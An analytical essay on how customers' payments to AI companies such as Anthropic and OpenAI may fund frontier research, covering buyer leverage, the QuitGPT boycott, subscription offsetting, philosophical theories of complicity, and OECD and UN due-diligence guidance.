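Anthropic relies less on any single customer than it used to, even though its biggest customers pay more. Its two largest each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). Each paid about $550 million. The average top-five customer paid three times as much in nine months of 2026 but supplied only 5% of revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch report that many customers have no long-term contract and can cut their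 spending at any time.

### When one buyer can change a supplier's plans

A *pivotal buyer* is one large enough that its decision alone can change a supplier's plans. A fast-growing supplier soon replaces even a very large customer, so size alone doesn't make a buyer pivotal. Anthropic's run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times. A customer supplying 5% of revenue would then have been worth about $4 billion a year, and Anthropic was adding that much run-rate revenue every two weeks. If its sales had been flat, losing that customer would have left it with chips it didn't need.

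Two of Anthropic's biggest customers cut back in 2026. Microsoft reduced its projected spending on Claude for its own staff, originally at least $1 billion a year, by more than a third, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta And Microsoft Reportedly Trim Anthropic Reliance*. At Meta, the number of employees using Claude Code fell from about 60,000 to 30,000, partly because of layoffs. Microsoft's cut alone was as large as 1.4 million people cancelling $20-a-month subscriptions, but it equalled only about one day of Anthropic's growth in October. Much of the work also stayed with frontier developers, since Microsoft steered its programmers towards OpenAI's models and Meta promoted tools that included one running on Meta's own models.

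A buyer can have more influence by promising to keep paying. Suppose a lender will finance a data centre only if an AI company's customers have committed to spending $1 billion a year. If the company has commitments of $800 million and a bank then signs up for $300 million, the data centre wouldn't go ahead without the bank. If the company already had commitments of $1.2 billion, the bank's contract would make no difference to this data centre, though it might help to finance the next one. ITPro reports that AI companies are pushing customers to sign multi-year contracts.

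Most of the pivotal buyers of computing power are AI companies. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, and few other tenants could take over payments of that size.

Resellers can be pivotal because they bring many customers at once. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies reselling Claude could favour their own models, according to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026). But if a reseller dropped Claude, its customers could still buy from Anthropic directly. In the earlier example of a business buying through a marketplace, Anthropic kept $55 of each $100 after serving costs and fees. It would keep $85 if the business bought directly. Anthropic would therefore keep as much as before if customers responsible for about 65% of the reseller's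 sales of Claude switched to buying directly.

Governments can also influence other buyers. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) reports that the US government blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 for refusing a military contract on ethical grounds, and that hours later OpenAI agreed to deploy its AI on classified military networks. The Defense Department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which gives companies that sell to the military a reason to avoid Claude. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses" as a result, according to TechRadar's *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*.

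Many consumers reacted the other way, and Claude became the top app in Apple's US store that weekend. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $20 billion in early March to about $80 billion by the end of October. It might have grown faster without the government's label, but the label didn't stop other customers from buying.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several AI companies. It resold OpenAI's models and had worked with the company for almost four years when SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding product that could compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and was already training a model jointly with Cursor.

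On 28 August, two weeks after SpaceX completed the purchase, OpenAI announced that it would end the contract. It explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI said Twitter had broken a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI proposed to cut off access on 12 November and to supply no new models before then.

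Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users' traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Programmers could still have used those models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or through Microsoft or Amazon. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Most of the money would probably have gone to OpenAI by another route or to another frontier developer.

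OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that gives Grok Build, as Cursor is now called, access to all its GPT-6 models. The agreement includes stronger protections over how SpaceX can use the models and their output, but neither company disclosed the price, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic reports two unconfirmed guesses about why OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before its share listing, and SpaceX may hope to rent it data-centre capacity.

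Since OpenAI kept supplying Cursor, this case doesn't show how much losing a large customer harms a developer's research. But SpaceX's purchase of Cursor changed what Cursor's customers were paying for. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models* reports that Cursor had built one of its coding models on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. Someone who chose Cursor because it wasn't a frontier developer would now be paying SpaceX, which is trying to become a leading one.

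### Moving $20 from one company to another

When a subscriber switches, one company gains roughly what the other loses. The effect on frontier research is

(margin at new company × share spent on research) − (margin at old company × share spent on research).

Suppose either company would keep $18.40 of the light subscriber's $20 as margin. The old company eventually spends 50% of any extra margin on research, and the new one spends 30%. Switching then reduces total research spending by $3.68 a month, while cancelling without a replacement reduces it by $9.20. Switching in the other direction would increase it by $3.68.

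If all frontier developers spend half, the light subscriber's choices compare like this:

| What the subscriber does | Change in frontier developers' monthly margin | Change in monthly research |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to another frontier developer | $0 | $0 |
| Stops using AI | −$18.40 | −$9.20 |
| Pays a company that runs an open-weight model and trains no frontier models | −$18.40 | −$9.20 |
| Moves to the old company's free tier and makes half as many requests | −$18.70 | −$9.35 |

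Using the free tier leaves the company slightly worse off because it still pays to serve the user. Advertising could reverse this. OpenAI has decided to show ads in ChatGPT, and if a free user's ads bring in more than the 30 cents it costs to serve them, the company makes money on that user. Free users also add to the user numbers a company can show investors.

Paying for an open-weight model still adds to demand for chips. A subscriber who stops using AI altogether avoids this but loses its benefits.

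By contrast, the company loses money on the heavy subscriber, so a cancellation would leave it more to spend on research. If the subscriber moved to a rival with similar prices and costs, the rival would take on the loss.

Switching companies can matter to someone who thinks one company is more careful or honest than another, even if total research stays the same, because it shifts money and influence between them. They have to judge how the companies will behave over the next several years, which is harder than comparing prices.

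Individuals can switch between AI companies easily, but businesses find it harder. Alberto (2026) reports in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that about 20% of chatbot users now have at least two of the apps, up from 5% in late 2023. In a poll of 500 US executives by the software company Zapier, cited by ITPro, 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off service the next day.

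### How rivals respond

A company that loses customers has less money for research but more reason to improve its product. Suppose customers who provide $100 million of margin a year leave one AI company for another, and the second company spends half of that gain on additional research. If the first company cuts its research by $50 million, their combined research spending stays the same. If it instead borrows money and spends an extra $20 million on research to win its customers back, the combined spending rises by $70 million.

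The first company could also respond with advertising or lower prices, which might leave less money for research. Its choice probably depends on how much money it has and whether it thinks customers left for a better model. Customers who left over a military contract, for example, won't necessarily return if the company's model gets better at coding.

A developer that loses market share won't necessarily spend less on compute. ChatGPT's share of the US mobile chatbot market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to Alberto. Yet OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as it reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. Competition may explain little of the increase, because the whole market was growing and investors were supplying more money. Still, a boycott that sends customers from one frontier developer to another could plausibly speed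 up frontier development.

### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

The QuitGPT campaign, which began in early 2026, asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, delete the app and use other chatbots, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* (2026). Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that some people who left objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Donald Trump. The campaign grew much larger at the end of February, when OpenAI announced its military contract. The campaign targeted OpenAI, so supporters could still pay Anthropic or Google.

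The organisers' figures grew quickly, but they don't all measure the same thing, and none is a count of cancelled subscriptions. The organisers first claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, which nobody had verified, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026). They later claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, but this included anyone who shared a boycott message or registered on the website, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. By early March they claimed 2.5 million signatures.

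Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, measured what people did with their phones. These are some of the results that Lee (2026) published in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT, 28 February | Up 295% from the day before |
| Average daily US uninstalls of ChatGPT, 28 February to 3 March | Up 200% from the previous 30 days |
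| US downloads of ChatGPT, 28 February | Down 13% from the day before |
| US daily users of ChatGPT, 1 March | Down 2% from the previous week |
| Worldwide daily users of ChatGPT, 2 March | Up 3% from the day before |
| US downloads of Claude, 28 February | Up 51% from the day before |
| Claude's subscription revenue through its app, 28 February | Up 25% from the day before |

The 295% increase in deletions may represent a small share of users, depending on how many normally delete the app. If one user in 10,000 does so on an ordinary day, about four in 10,000 did on 28 February. The 2% fall in daily users is a better guide to how many people stopped using ChatGPT, although the data end on 3 March and some of those users may have returned. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription, and someone who cancels may keep the app and use the free tier.

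Many of those who left seem to have gone to Claude, which overtook ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time. Gemini's US downloads also rose, by 9%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large as Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. A shift that barely affected OpenAI could therefore be very important to Anthropic. However, some of Claude's new users may never have used ChatGPT and may have tried Claude because they saw Anthropic in the news.

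The boycott had no visible effect on OpenAI's revenue. If 10 million people left and 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, as Alberto imagines, OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026. Even if all 2.5 million signatures came from $20 subscribers who cancelled, the loss would be $600 million a year, or 2%. OpenAI says its revenue kept growing quickly later in the year.

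An effect on OpenAI's policies would be harder to see. The company faced criticism in the press and on social media at the same time as the cancellations, so even if it changed its dealings with the military soon afterwards, the lost subscribers might not be the reason.

### Lost sales and bad publicity

Boycotts can succeed without costing a company much in sales. Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) found that US corporations boycotted between 1990 and 2005 were more likely to make concessions when the boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already been declining. A company in decline may give in to avoid more bad publicity, even if few customers have joined the boycott.

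By that standard, QuitGPT had a good chance of winning something, because it attracted a lot of attention and ChatGPT had been losing market share for a year. Rutger Bregman, a historian and early supporter, argued that it resembled successful boycotts, such as the one over Nestlé's marketing of infant formula, because it had a clear target and people had good alternatives. The Nestlé boycott began in 1977 and lasted about seven years, until the company agreed to follow an international code.

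In a boycott, what the boycotters demand matters as much as how much attention they get. If a military contract brings an AI company $50 million of margin a year and a boycott over it costs $100 million a year, dropping the contract would save the company money. Stopping frontier development would cost far more, because most customers would probably leave for competitors' newer models. To make the company stop, a boycott would have to threaten an even larger loss.

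Bad publicity could still affect frontier development in ways that wouldn't show up in subscription figures. It might make researchers less willing to join a company, or encourage politicians to regulate it.

### How large and how long a boycott would have to be

Alberto takes a threshold from an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which groups of 20 people had settled on a shared convention. A minority who wanted a different convention failed to persuade the rest until they made up 25% of the group, and then everyone switched. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would be 225 million people. But the people in the experiment needed to agree with one another, whereas a ChatGPT user can leave regardless of what other users do. A boycott could also change how many chips a company orders long before a quarter of its customers had left.

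In a growing market, a boycott mostly delays the date when the company needs a given amount of capacity. If demand doubles every T months and a share b of customers leaves for good, the delay is

T × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − b)).

This assumes that demand keeps growing at the same rate after they leave. If it doubles every year, the delays are:

| Customers lost, by share of demand | Delay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days |
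| 2% | 11 days |
| 10% | 1.8 months |
| 25% | 5 months |
| 50% | 12 months |

The delays are shorter when demand grows faster. At the pace of Anthropic's growth in the year to the first half of 2026, losing 10% of demand would have caused a delay of only about two weeks. If demand doubled every three years instead, the same loss would cause a delay of more than five months. Investors might also treat a boycott as a sign that growth was ending, which could make the effect much larger.

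A boycott also has to last, because AI companies order chips far ahead. If customers leave for three months and the company expects them back, it has no reason to order fewer chips for the following year. It would cut those orders only if it expected the customers to still be gone when the chips arrive, so the boycott would probably need to last more than a year, or look as though it would.

Individual subscribers can't reach the higher rows of the table at Anthropic, because subscriptions bring in only about 21% of its revenue. If every subscriber left, the company would lose about $17 billion of run-rate revenue, which is less than two months of growth at October's pace. Its five largest customers account for a quarter of its revenue, as much as 84 million people would pay on the $20 plan. If all five moved much of their work to other frontier models, as Microsoft and Meta have done, Anthropic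 would need fewer chips and its competitors would need more.

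## What customers are responsible for

On the simplest view, buyers are responsible for the effects they could reasonably expect their purchases to have. Their responsibility grows with the size of the expected effect, and they have none if there is no expected effect.

If half of any extra margin eventually goes to research, a light subscriber adds about $9 a month to Anthropic's research. One of its five largest customers pays $185 million a month on average. If it bought through a cloud marketplace on the same terms as the business in the earlier example, it would add about $51 million, as much as 5.5 million light subscribers. (Large customers negotiate discounts, so the real figure is probably lower.)

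It's harder to tell whether the heavy subscriber speeds up research or slows it down. Anthropic loses $226 a month on this subscriber, which would reduce its research spending by about $1,360 over a year. But the subscriber also brings in $2,400 of annual revenue, which corresponds to about $3,500 of investment at the average rate of $1.45 per dollar of revenue. If investors responded that strongly and half their money went to research, they would add about $1,740, more than the $1,360 reduction. Their true response could be much weaker, though, and might not offset that reduction.

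### Shares, blame and credit

Dividing the total effect by the number of customers can give the wrong answer about what each customer is responsible for. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gives an example in which four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. One of the four could instead save ten other people alone, and a fifth person would take the empty place on the platform. This rescuer's equal share of the miners is 25 lives, but staying saves no additional miners and leaves the ten other people to die.

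A subscriber whose payment only replaces money that investors would have supplied is in a similar position.

The effects of different contributors can also add up to more than the whole. If a data centre needs both a customer's contract and a lender's money to exist, the customer and the lender are each responsible for the entire data centre, and the involvement of one doesn't halve the responsibility of the other.

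Someone who thinks faster development is good can use the same figures to credit customers. If the next model leads to new medical treatments, the large customer helped make them available sooner, and a person who cancelled delayed them slightly.

People don't usually treat blame and credit alike. Joshua Knobe (2003) asked people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. People might therefore blame a buyer who only wants homework help if the purchase has a harmful side effect, but give the buyer no credit for a good one. If responsibility depends only on expected effects, treating the two cases differently is a mistake.

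Customers can't claim credit just because they think faster development will probably be good. If getting a model a month early has an 80% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 20% chance of causing 10,000 deaths, the expected effect is a net loss of 1,200 lives.

### What the buyer gets from the product

Ladish thought OpenAI was reckless but didn't recommend that people who worry about AI stop paying for ChatGPT. He thought such tools were useful for work and also helped people understand AI systems.

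The relevant benefit of a paid model is its improvement over the best alternative. If a paid model makes a safety researcher 6% more productive and a free or open-weight model would make them 5% more productive, only the extra percentage point can justify the payment. A researcher who studies how Claude behaves, however, has no substitute for Claude.

This argument is easy to abuse. An animal welfare campaigner could use it to justify eating whatever the nearest restaurant serves, because that leaves more time for campaigning. If someone subscribes for work at a fixed monthly fee, using the product only for work and not for entertainment doesn't reduce what the company receives, and it saves the company some serving costs.

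Entertainment is also a benefit, but whether it outweighs the harm depends on how dangerous frontier development is. The invented example in the section on single purchases gave 0.024 expected deaths for a $240 subscription. If we value preventing a death at $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use, that is $240,000 of expected harm. Hardly anyone would value the entertainment from a chatbot that highly. The expected harm would fall to $240, the price of the subscription, if a year of Anthropic's revenue raised the chance of the catastrophe by one in a million instead of one in a thousand.

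### Taking part without making a difference

Some philosophers think people can be responsible for a harm even if it would have happened without them. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the firestorm would have been about as deadly with one fewer. Kutz argues that the airmen were still accountable for what they did together, because each intended to do his part in a group's act, which Kutz calls a *participatory intention*.

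The legal philosopher John Gardner disagrees, arguing in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that accomplices do make a causal difference, through what they help or encourage the main wrongdoer to do. If he is right, taking part with no effect might reveal something bad about a person but doesn't make them complicit.

Gardner's view has trouble with harms that had more causes than were needed to produce them. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. On his account, the people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

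Parfit's principle is hard to apply to subscriptions. Suppose a company has 10 million identical subscribers and needs revenue from at least 6 million of them to fund its next model. The smallest group that could stop the model by leaving has 4,000,001 subscribers, and any 4,000,001 would do. Every subscriber therefore belongs to some of these groups and not to others. If belonging to one is enough to have done something wrong, all 10 million have, even though the model would still have been stopped if almost 6 million of them had stayed and the rest had left. If it isn't enough, we can't use the principle to determine who has done something wrong.

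Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005) argues that an individual's emissions needn't be wrong even though climate change is a serious problem. He imagines driving a fuel-hungry car on a sunny Sunday just for fun, and considers a long list of moral principles that might forbid it. He finds that each one is implausible or doesn't apply.

In one of his examples, five people are pushing a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, when three would be enough. He argues that a sixth person who joins in makes no difference but is still a cause of the death, because this person intends the harm and is doing something unusual. The Sunday driver intends no harm and is doing something normal, and the same is true of most people who pay for a chatbot.

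Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is weakest where he treats a tiny or unlikely effect as no effect, because a purchase that almost certainly changes nothing can still have an expected effect. His argument works better against Parfit, because if an act really is harmless, it is fair to ask why other people's acts should make it wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong still thinks individuals have a duty to get governments to act.

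Iris Marion Young reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who is about to become homeless although nobody has treated her especially badly. Landlords, employers and officials have mostly followed the accepted rules. Young thinks everyone whose ordinary actions help produce such an injustice shares a responsibility to change it, though they are not guilty of it. They can meet this responsibility only by acting with others. What each person should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organise.

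If frontier development is unjust, Young's account would ask subscribers to campaign for better rules. Cancelling alone and doing nothing else wouldn't be enough.

Martha Nussbaum objects in the foreword to Young's book that a responsibility is empty if nobody is to blame for neglecting it. She argues that someone who should have helped last year and didn't is at fault now. Young's account also fits AI less well than housing, because a handful of companies knowingly decide to train frontier models, so we can find people who could be responsible without a theory of blameless injustice.

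### Does paying mean joining the research?

Under Kutz's account, a subscriber's intentions matter. Most subscribers want answers to their questions, and would be just as happy if the company never trained another model. They may know that the company spends some of their money on research, especially if they have read Friar's statement that revenue pays for more compute, but knowing this isn't the same as intending it. If it were, anyone who buys bread would be taking part in whatever the baker does with the profit.

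Other customers come closer to joining the developer's project. Someone might subscribe because they want the company to reach advanced AI first. A business might sign a long contract so that the developer can finance a data centre, or assign its own experts to correct an unreleased model's mistakes. These customers are trying to help the project, or at least doing some of its work. A subscriber who lets the company train on their conversations falls between these customers and ordinary ones, since they provide material for the next model but may not care whether the company builds it.

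It can still be wrong to knowingly help someone do harm, even if you don't share their aim. A shopkeeper shouldn't sell a knife to a customer who has just said they plan to murder someone. But that sale makes a particular crime easier, whereas a $20 subscription has a tiny expected effect on research that may turn out well.

Perhaps people object to rewarding a company they think is behaving badly. A commenter replying to Ladish compared this with the sporting and cultural boycotts of apartheid South Africa, which didn't pressure the government mainly through money. The same commenter guessed that steady income from customers might make OpenAI less reckless, because it would depend less on investors who want quick results. This is possible, but the income also helps OpenAI attract those investors.

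### Offsetting a subscription

Ladish divided his $480 equally between GovAI, which works on AI policy, and MIRI, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He matched his ChatGPT fees dollar for dollar because that was an obvious figure for people to settle on, and admitted he had no principled reason for it. Dickens also decided to give a dollar for every dollar he spends on Claude, or an extra $240 a year, though he wasn't sure offsetting makes sense. His own estimates imply that it would take a donation of about $29 at the median, or $418 at the mean, to offset Ladish's fees.

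Giving an amount equal to the subscription price doesn't reflect the subscription's effect on research. The heavy subscriber would have to give $2,400 a year, even though they might be slowing research down. The light subscriber would give $240, after adding about $110 to research.

An offset is most convincing when it cancels the same harm to the same people. In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome argues that people who properly offset their carbon emissions do no harm, because they leave no more greenhouse gas in the atmosphere than if they had never emitted any. A donation to AI safety could work the same way if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe by as much as a subscription increased it, so that everyone faced the same risk as before.

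But nobody can measure either change, and AI risk has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon. The donation might also achieve little. MIRI's staff told Ladish that the organisation could use more money but wasn't badly short of it. If other donors already fund the best projects, another $240 may go to a weaker one.

Some harms would remain even if the overall risk stayed the same. If a subscription helps pay for a model that puts a translator out of work, a grant to safety researchers doesn't help the translator. People who think some acts are wrong whatever their total effect would object more broadly, because paying to prevent one burglary doesn't make it acceptable to pay for another.

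Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their donations, often object that the best donation doesn't depend on what the donor buys. If $240 would do more good at a malaria charity than at an AI safety charity, the malaria charity is the better choice whether or not the donor pays for ChatGPT.

Ladish thought this was a decent point but not enough to give up on offsets. A public donation shows that the donor cares enough to spend money, which can help people coordinate on a shared problem. It also gets people to notice that they are contributing to a harm. He compared donating to being vegan, which he thinks may do more good as a signal than through its direct effects.

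An offset also has to be money the donor would not otherwise have given. If Ladish would have given GovAI and MIRI $480 anyway, calling it an offset changes nothing. Offsetting could also make things worse if donating makes people comfortable buying subscriptions they would not otherwise have bought.

### Causing harm, contributing to it and being linked to it

Companies that buy AI can consult official standards. The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applies the same distinctions to AI in voluntary guidance. It released the guidance at a 2026 summit in India, according to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*.

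| How the company is involved | The OECD's example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Its AI model leaks users' private data | Stop, and repair the damage |
| It contributes to the harm | It sells software for monitoring workers to a customer known for illegal union busting | Stop contributing, repair its part of the damage, and press the customer to change |
| It is directly linked to the harm | It trains a cancer-detecting AI on images from a supplier whose workers suffer mentally from labelling them | Press the supplier to prevent or reduce the harm |

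A company can move from one row to another. The OECD says that the developer of the cancer-detecting AI may in time become a contributor if it keeps buying labelled images and does nothing about the workers' conditions.

This mostly doesn't apply to an AI company's customers, because the OECD counts only substantial contributions, not minor or trivial ones. A business that pays Anthropic $10,000 a month spends $60,000 in half a year, about 1/150,000 of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. A customer that supplies 5% of Anthropic's revenue, or whose contract makes a data centre possible, might count as a substantial contributor.

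It is less clear that frontier development counts as a harm under these standards. They deal with *adverse impacts*, such as discrimination or loss of privacy. Training a more capable model isn't an adverse impact in itself, though it could lead to some. Customers are also only loosely connected to that training. If a bank uses Claude to answer its customers, how Anthropic made that version of Claude is the bank's concern. The bank is less connected to next year's model because it doesn't use it yet, though its payments may help fund it.

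The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) applies the Guiding Principles to businesses that buy AI but don't develop it. It deals mostly with AI for narrow tasks and doesn't directly cover development, so it doesn't settle the question either.

Customers face little risk under the law on complicity. The United Nations' summary of international criminal law defines aiding a crime as knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on the crime. Training a frontier model isn't generally a crime. Outside the law, people may call a company complicit just because it seems to benefit from someone else's abuse. Under the Guiding Principles, companies also can't offset a failure to respect human rights with good works.

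### What leverage requires

*Leverage* is the ability to change another organisation's harmful practices. The Guiding Principles expect a company to use any leverage it has, and to seek more if it has too little, for example by offering incentives or working with other companies. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after checking whether leaving would itself cause harm. John Ruggie, who wrote the principles, added in a letter about supply chains that leaving must be an option, especially when abuses are severe and nothing improves within a reasonable time (Ruggie, 2016).

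A company has more reason to stay with a supplier that provides something essential it can't reasonably get elsewhere. If it stays, it must keep trying to reduce the harm and accept any damage to its reputation or finances. The more severe the abuse, the sooner it should expect to see change.

The OECD guidance covers companies outside the technology industry that simply use AI. It recommends that they find out which AI systems they use and who develops them, then examine the riskier ones more closely. If their AI poses no significant risk, they can deal with other problems first.

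When a supplier looks risky, the customer should ask which safety standards it follows, what dangers it has found, how it decided which to address first and whether its measures are working. If the supplier won't answer, the customer can use academic studies or independent safety ratings. The customer can also write its expectations into contracts, make future orders depend on the supplier's conduct, talk to regulators or warn the supplier that it might leave.

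As with boycotts, this approach suits modest demands, such as paying for outside safety tests, better than a demand to stop frontier development.

Small customers have more leverage together. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights points out that many businesses buy from the same AI developers, so they can share what they learn and press for changes as a group. About 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, for a total of at least $1.9 billion. Customers acting as a group would need to comply with competition law, which restricts what companies can agree to do together.

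The OECD treats leaving a supplier as a last resort and warns that general-purpose AI developers can be difficult or impossible to do without. Customers can replace one developer more easily than they can do without the whole industry. Microsoft and Meta moved work away from Claude in 2026, but mostly to other frontier developers. A company that can't leave should keep monitoring the supplier and reconsider if circumstances change, and the OECD suggests that it explain its decision publicly.

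OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* criticizes the guidance for not identifying many of AI's human and environmental risks. The OECD left the list of risks open so that the guidance wouldn't go out of date. A company worried about frontier development can therefore use the guidance to question its supplier, but another company could follow every step without considering frontier development.

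### Size, knowledge and alternatives

The Guiding Principles apply to companies of every size, but what each must do varies with its size and the severity of the harm. A shop with two Claude subscriptions might read an independent safety rating once a year. A company that spends $1 billion could assign staff to examine Anthropic's safety work and make its next contract depend on what they find.

Large buyers also have less excuse for not knowing. A company that spends $10 million a year on AI could pay for 100 hours of research at $500 an hour for another 0.5%. Its lawyers may well have read Anthropic's prospectus, which warns of existential risks, while most subscribers have not.

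Two customers who pay the same amount and know the same things can have different responsibilities if their alternatives differ. Suppose one hospital uses a frontier model to sort routine letters, which an open-weight model would do nearly as well. Another uses the frontier model to check scans, where it finds cancers that every cheaper model misses. If both hospitals think frontier development is dangerous, the first should probably switch, while the second has a good reason to stay and should use whatever leverage it has.

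An individual subscriber has almost no leverage but can usually leave easily. Someone who thinks frontier development is dangerous and barely uses their $20 plan should probably cancel it, because the company keeps about 92% of what they pay.

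## What developers are responsible for

A customer's payment funds model training only if somebody at an AI company decides to spend it that way. Developers criticised for that decision can give three replies, each partly right: customers want the product, a competitor would build the same thing anyway, and a careful company needs the sales to influence how the rest of the industry behaves.

### Meeting demand

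People want these products, and advertising alone could hardly have created that demand. The Indian Express reported that a group of customers that had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier was spending about $900 by September 2026, even after counting those who had cut back or left.

But Anthropic also decides what to offer and how hard to sell it. It cut prices on new models in the third quarter of 2026, when demand already exceeded what its chips could handle, and it pays other companies to resell Claude. In its prospectus, as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, it calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine". People try Claude on their own and then press their employers to buy it. Free and cheap plans therefore create some of the business demand, and the advertising may be worth the loss on a heavy subscriber who costs the company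 $226 a month.

The company also chooses whom to serve. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It keeps earning money from them while it investigates, so stricter enforcement would reduce its sales.

Anthropic, not its customers, signed the contracts for its computing power. It has committed about $900 billion before the demand exists, so it has a strong reason to find more customers.

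The demand defence is weakest for research. Serving people who want today's Claude takes only inference, yet about two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending goes to training, research and internal use. Customers do want newer models, and those released in the previous six months bring in most of the company's revenue. But customers want the newest model partly because companies keep releasing new ones. Suppose two companies sell equally good models and their customers are content. If one releases a better model, the other's customers start to leave. The second company can then say that demand forces it to catch up, but its rival's research created that demand.

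Even when a company did nothing to create demand for its product, that demand shows only that building the product is profitable. A chemist shouldn't sell a dangerous diet pill, for example, even if many customers want it.

Blaming shareholders would be a poor excuse for Anthropic. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose most of the board.

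### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this defence in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. The paper opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

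1. If this company doesn't build the next frontier model, another company will.
2. The world will therefore be the same whether or not this company builds it.
3. Building the model can't be wrong because of its effects if it makes no difference to them.

Step 2 follows from step 1 if the replacement is complete, meaning that the rival builds an equally capable model on the same date and with the same safeguards. In practice, replacement is usually partial, and the developer is then responsible for the difference between its own conduct and its rival's.

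Suppose company A plans to release a model on 1 January. Criminals will use it for cyberattacks that cost $2 billion a month until the end of December, when software makers finish fixing the flaws it exploits. If A doesn't build the model, company B might.

| What happens | Months of attacks | Damage per month | Total damage | Compared with A building it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A builds it | 12 | $2bn | $24bn | – |
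| B builds it by 1 January with the same safeguards | 12 | $2bn | $24bn | No difference |
| B builds it by 1 April with the same safeguards | 9 | $2bn | $18bn | $6bn less |
| B builds it by 1 April with stronger safeguards | 9 | $1bn | $9bn | $15bn less |
| B builds it by 1 April with weaker safeguards | 9 | $3bn | $27bn | $3bn more |
| Nobody builds it that year | 0 | $0 | $0 | $24bn less |

With a three-month delay, A does less harm by staying out unless B's model causes at least a third more damage each month. The same method works for benefits. If the model would also save 1,000 lives a month, a three-month delay would result in 3,000 more deaths.

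The delay reduces the damage only because the software makers are already fixing flaws. If they started only after the first attacks, and always needed 12 months, B's later release would postpone the $24 billion in damage without reducing it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes a similar point about slowing AI down. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

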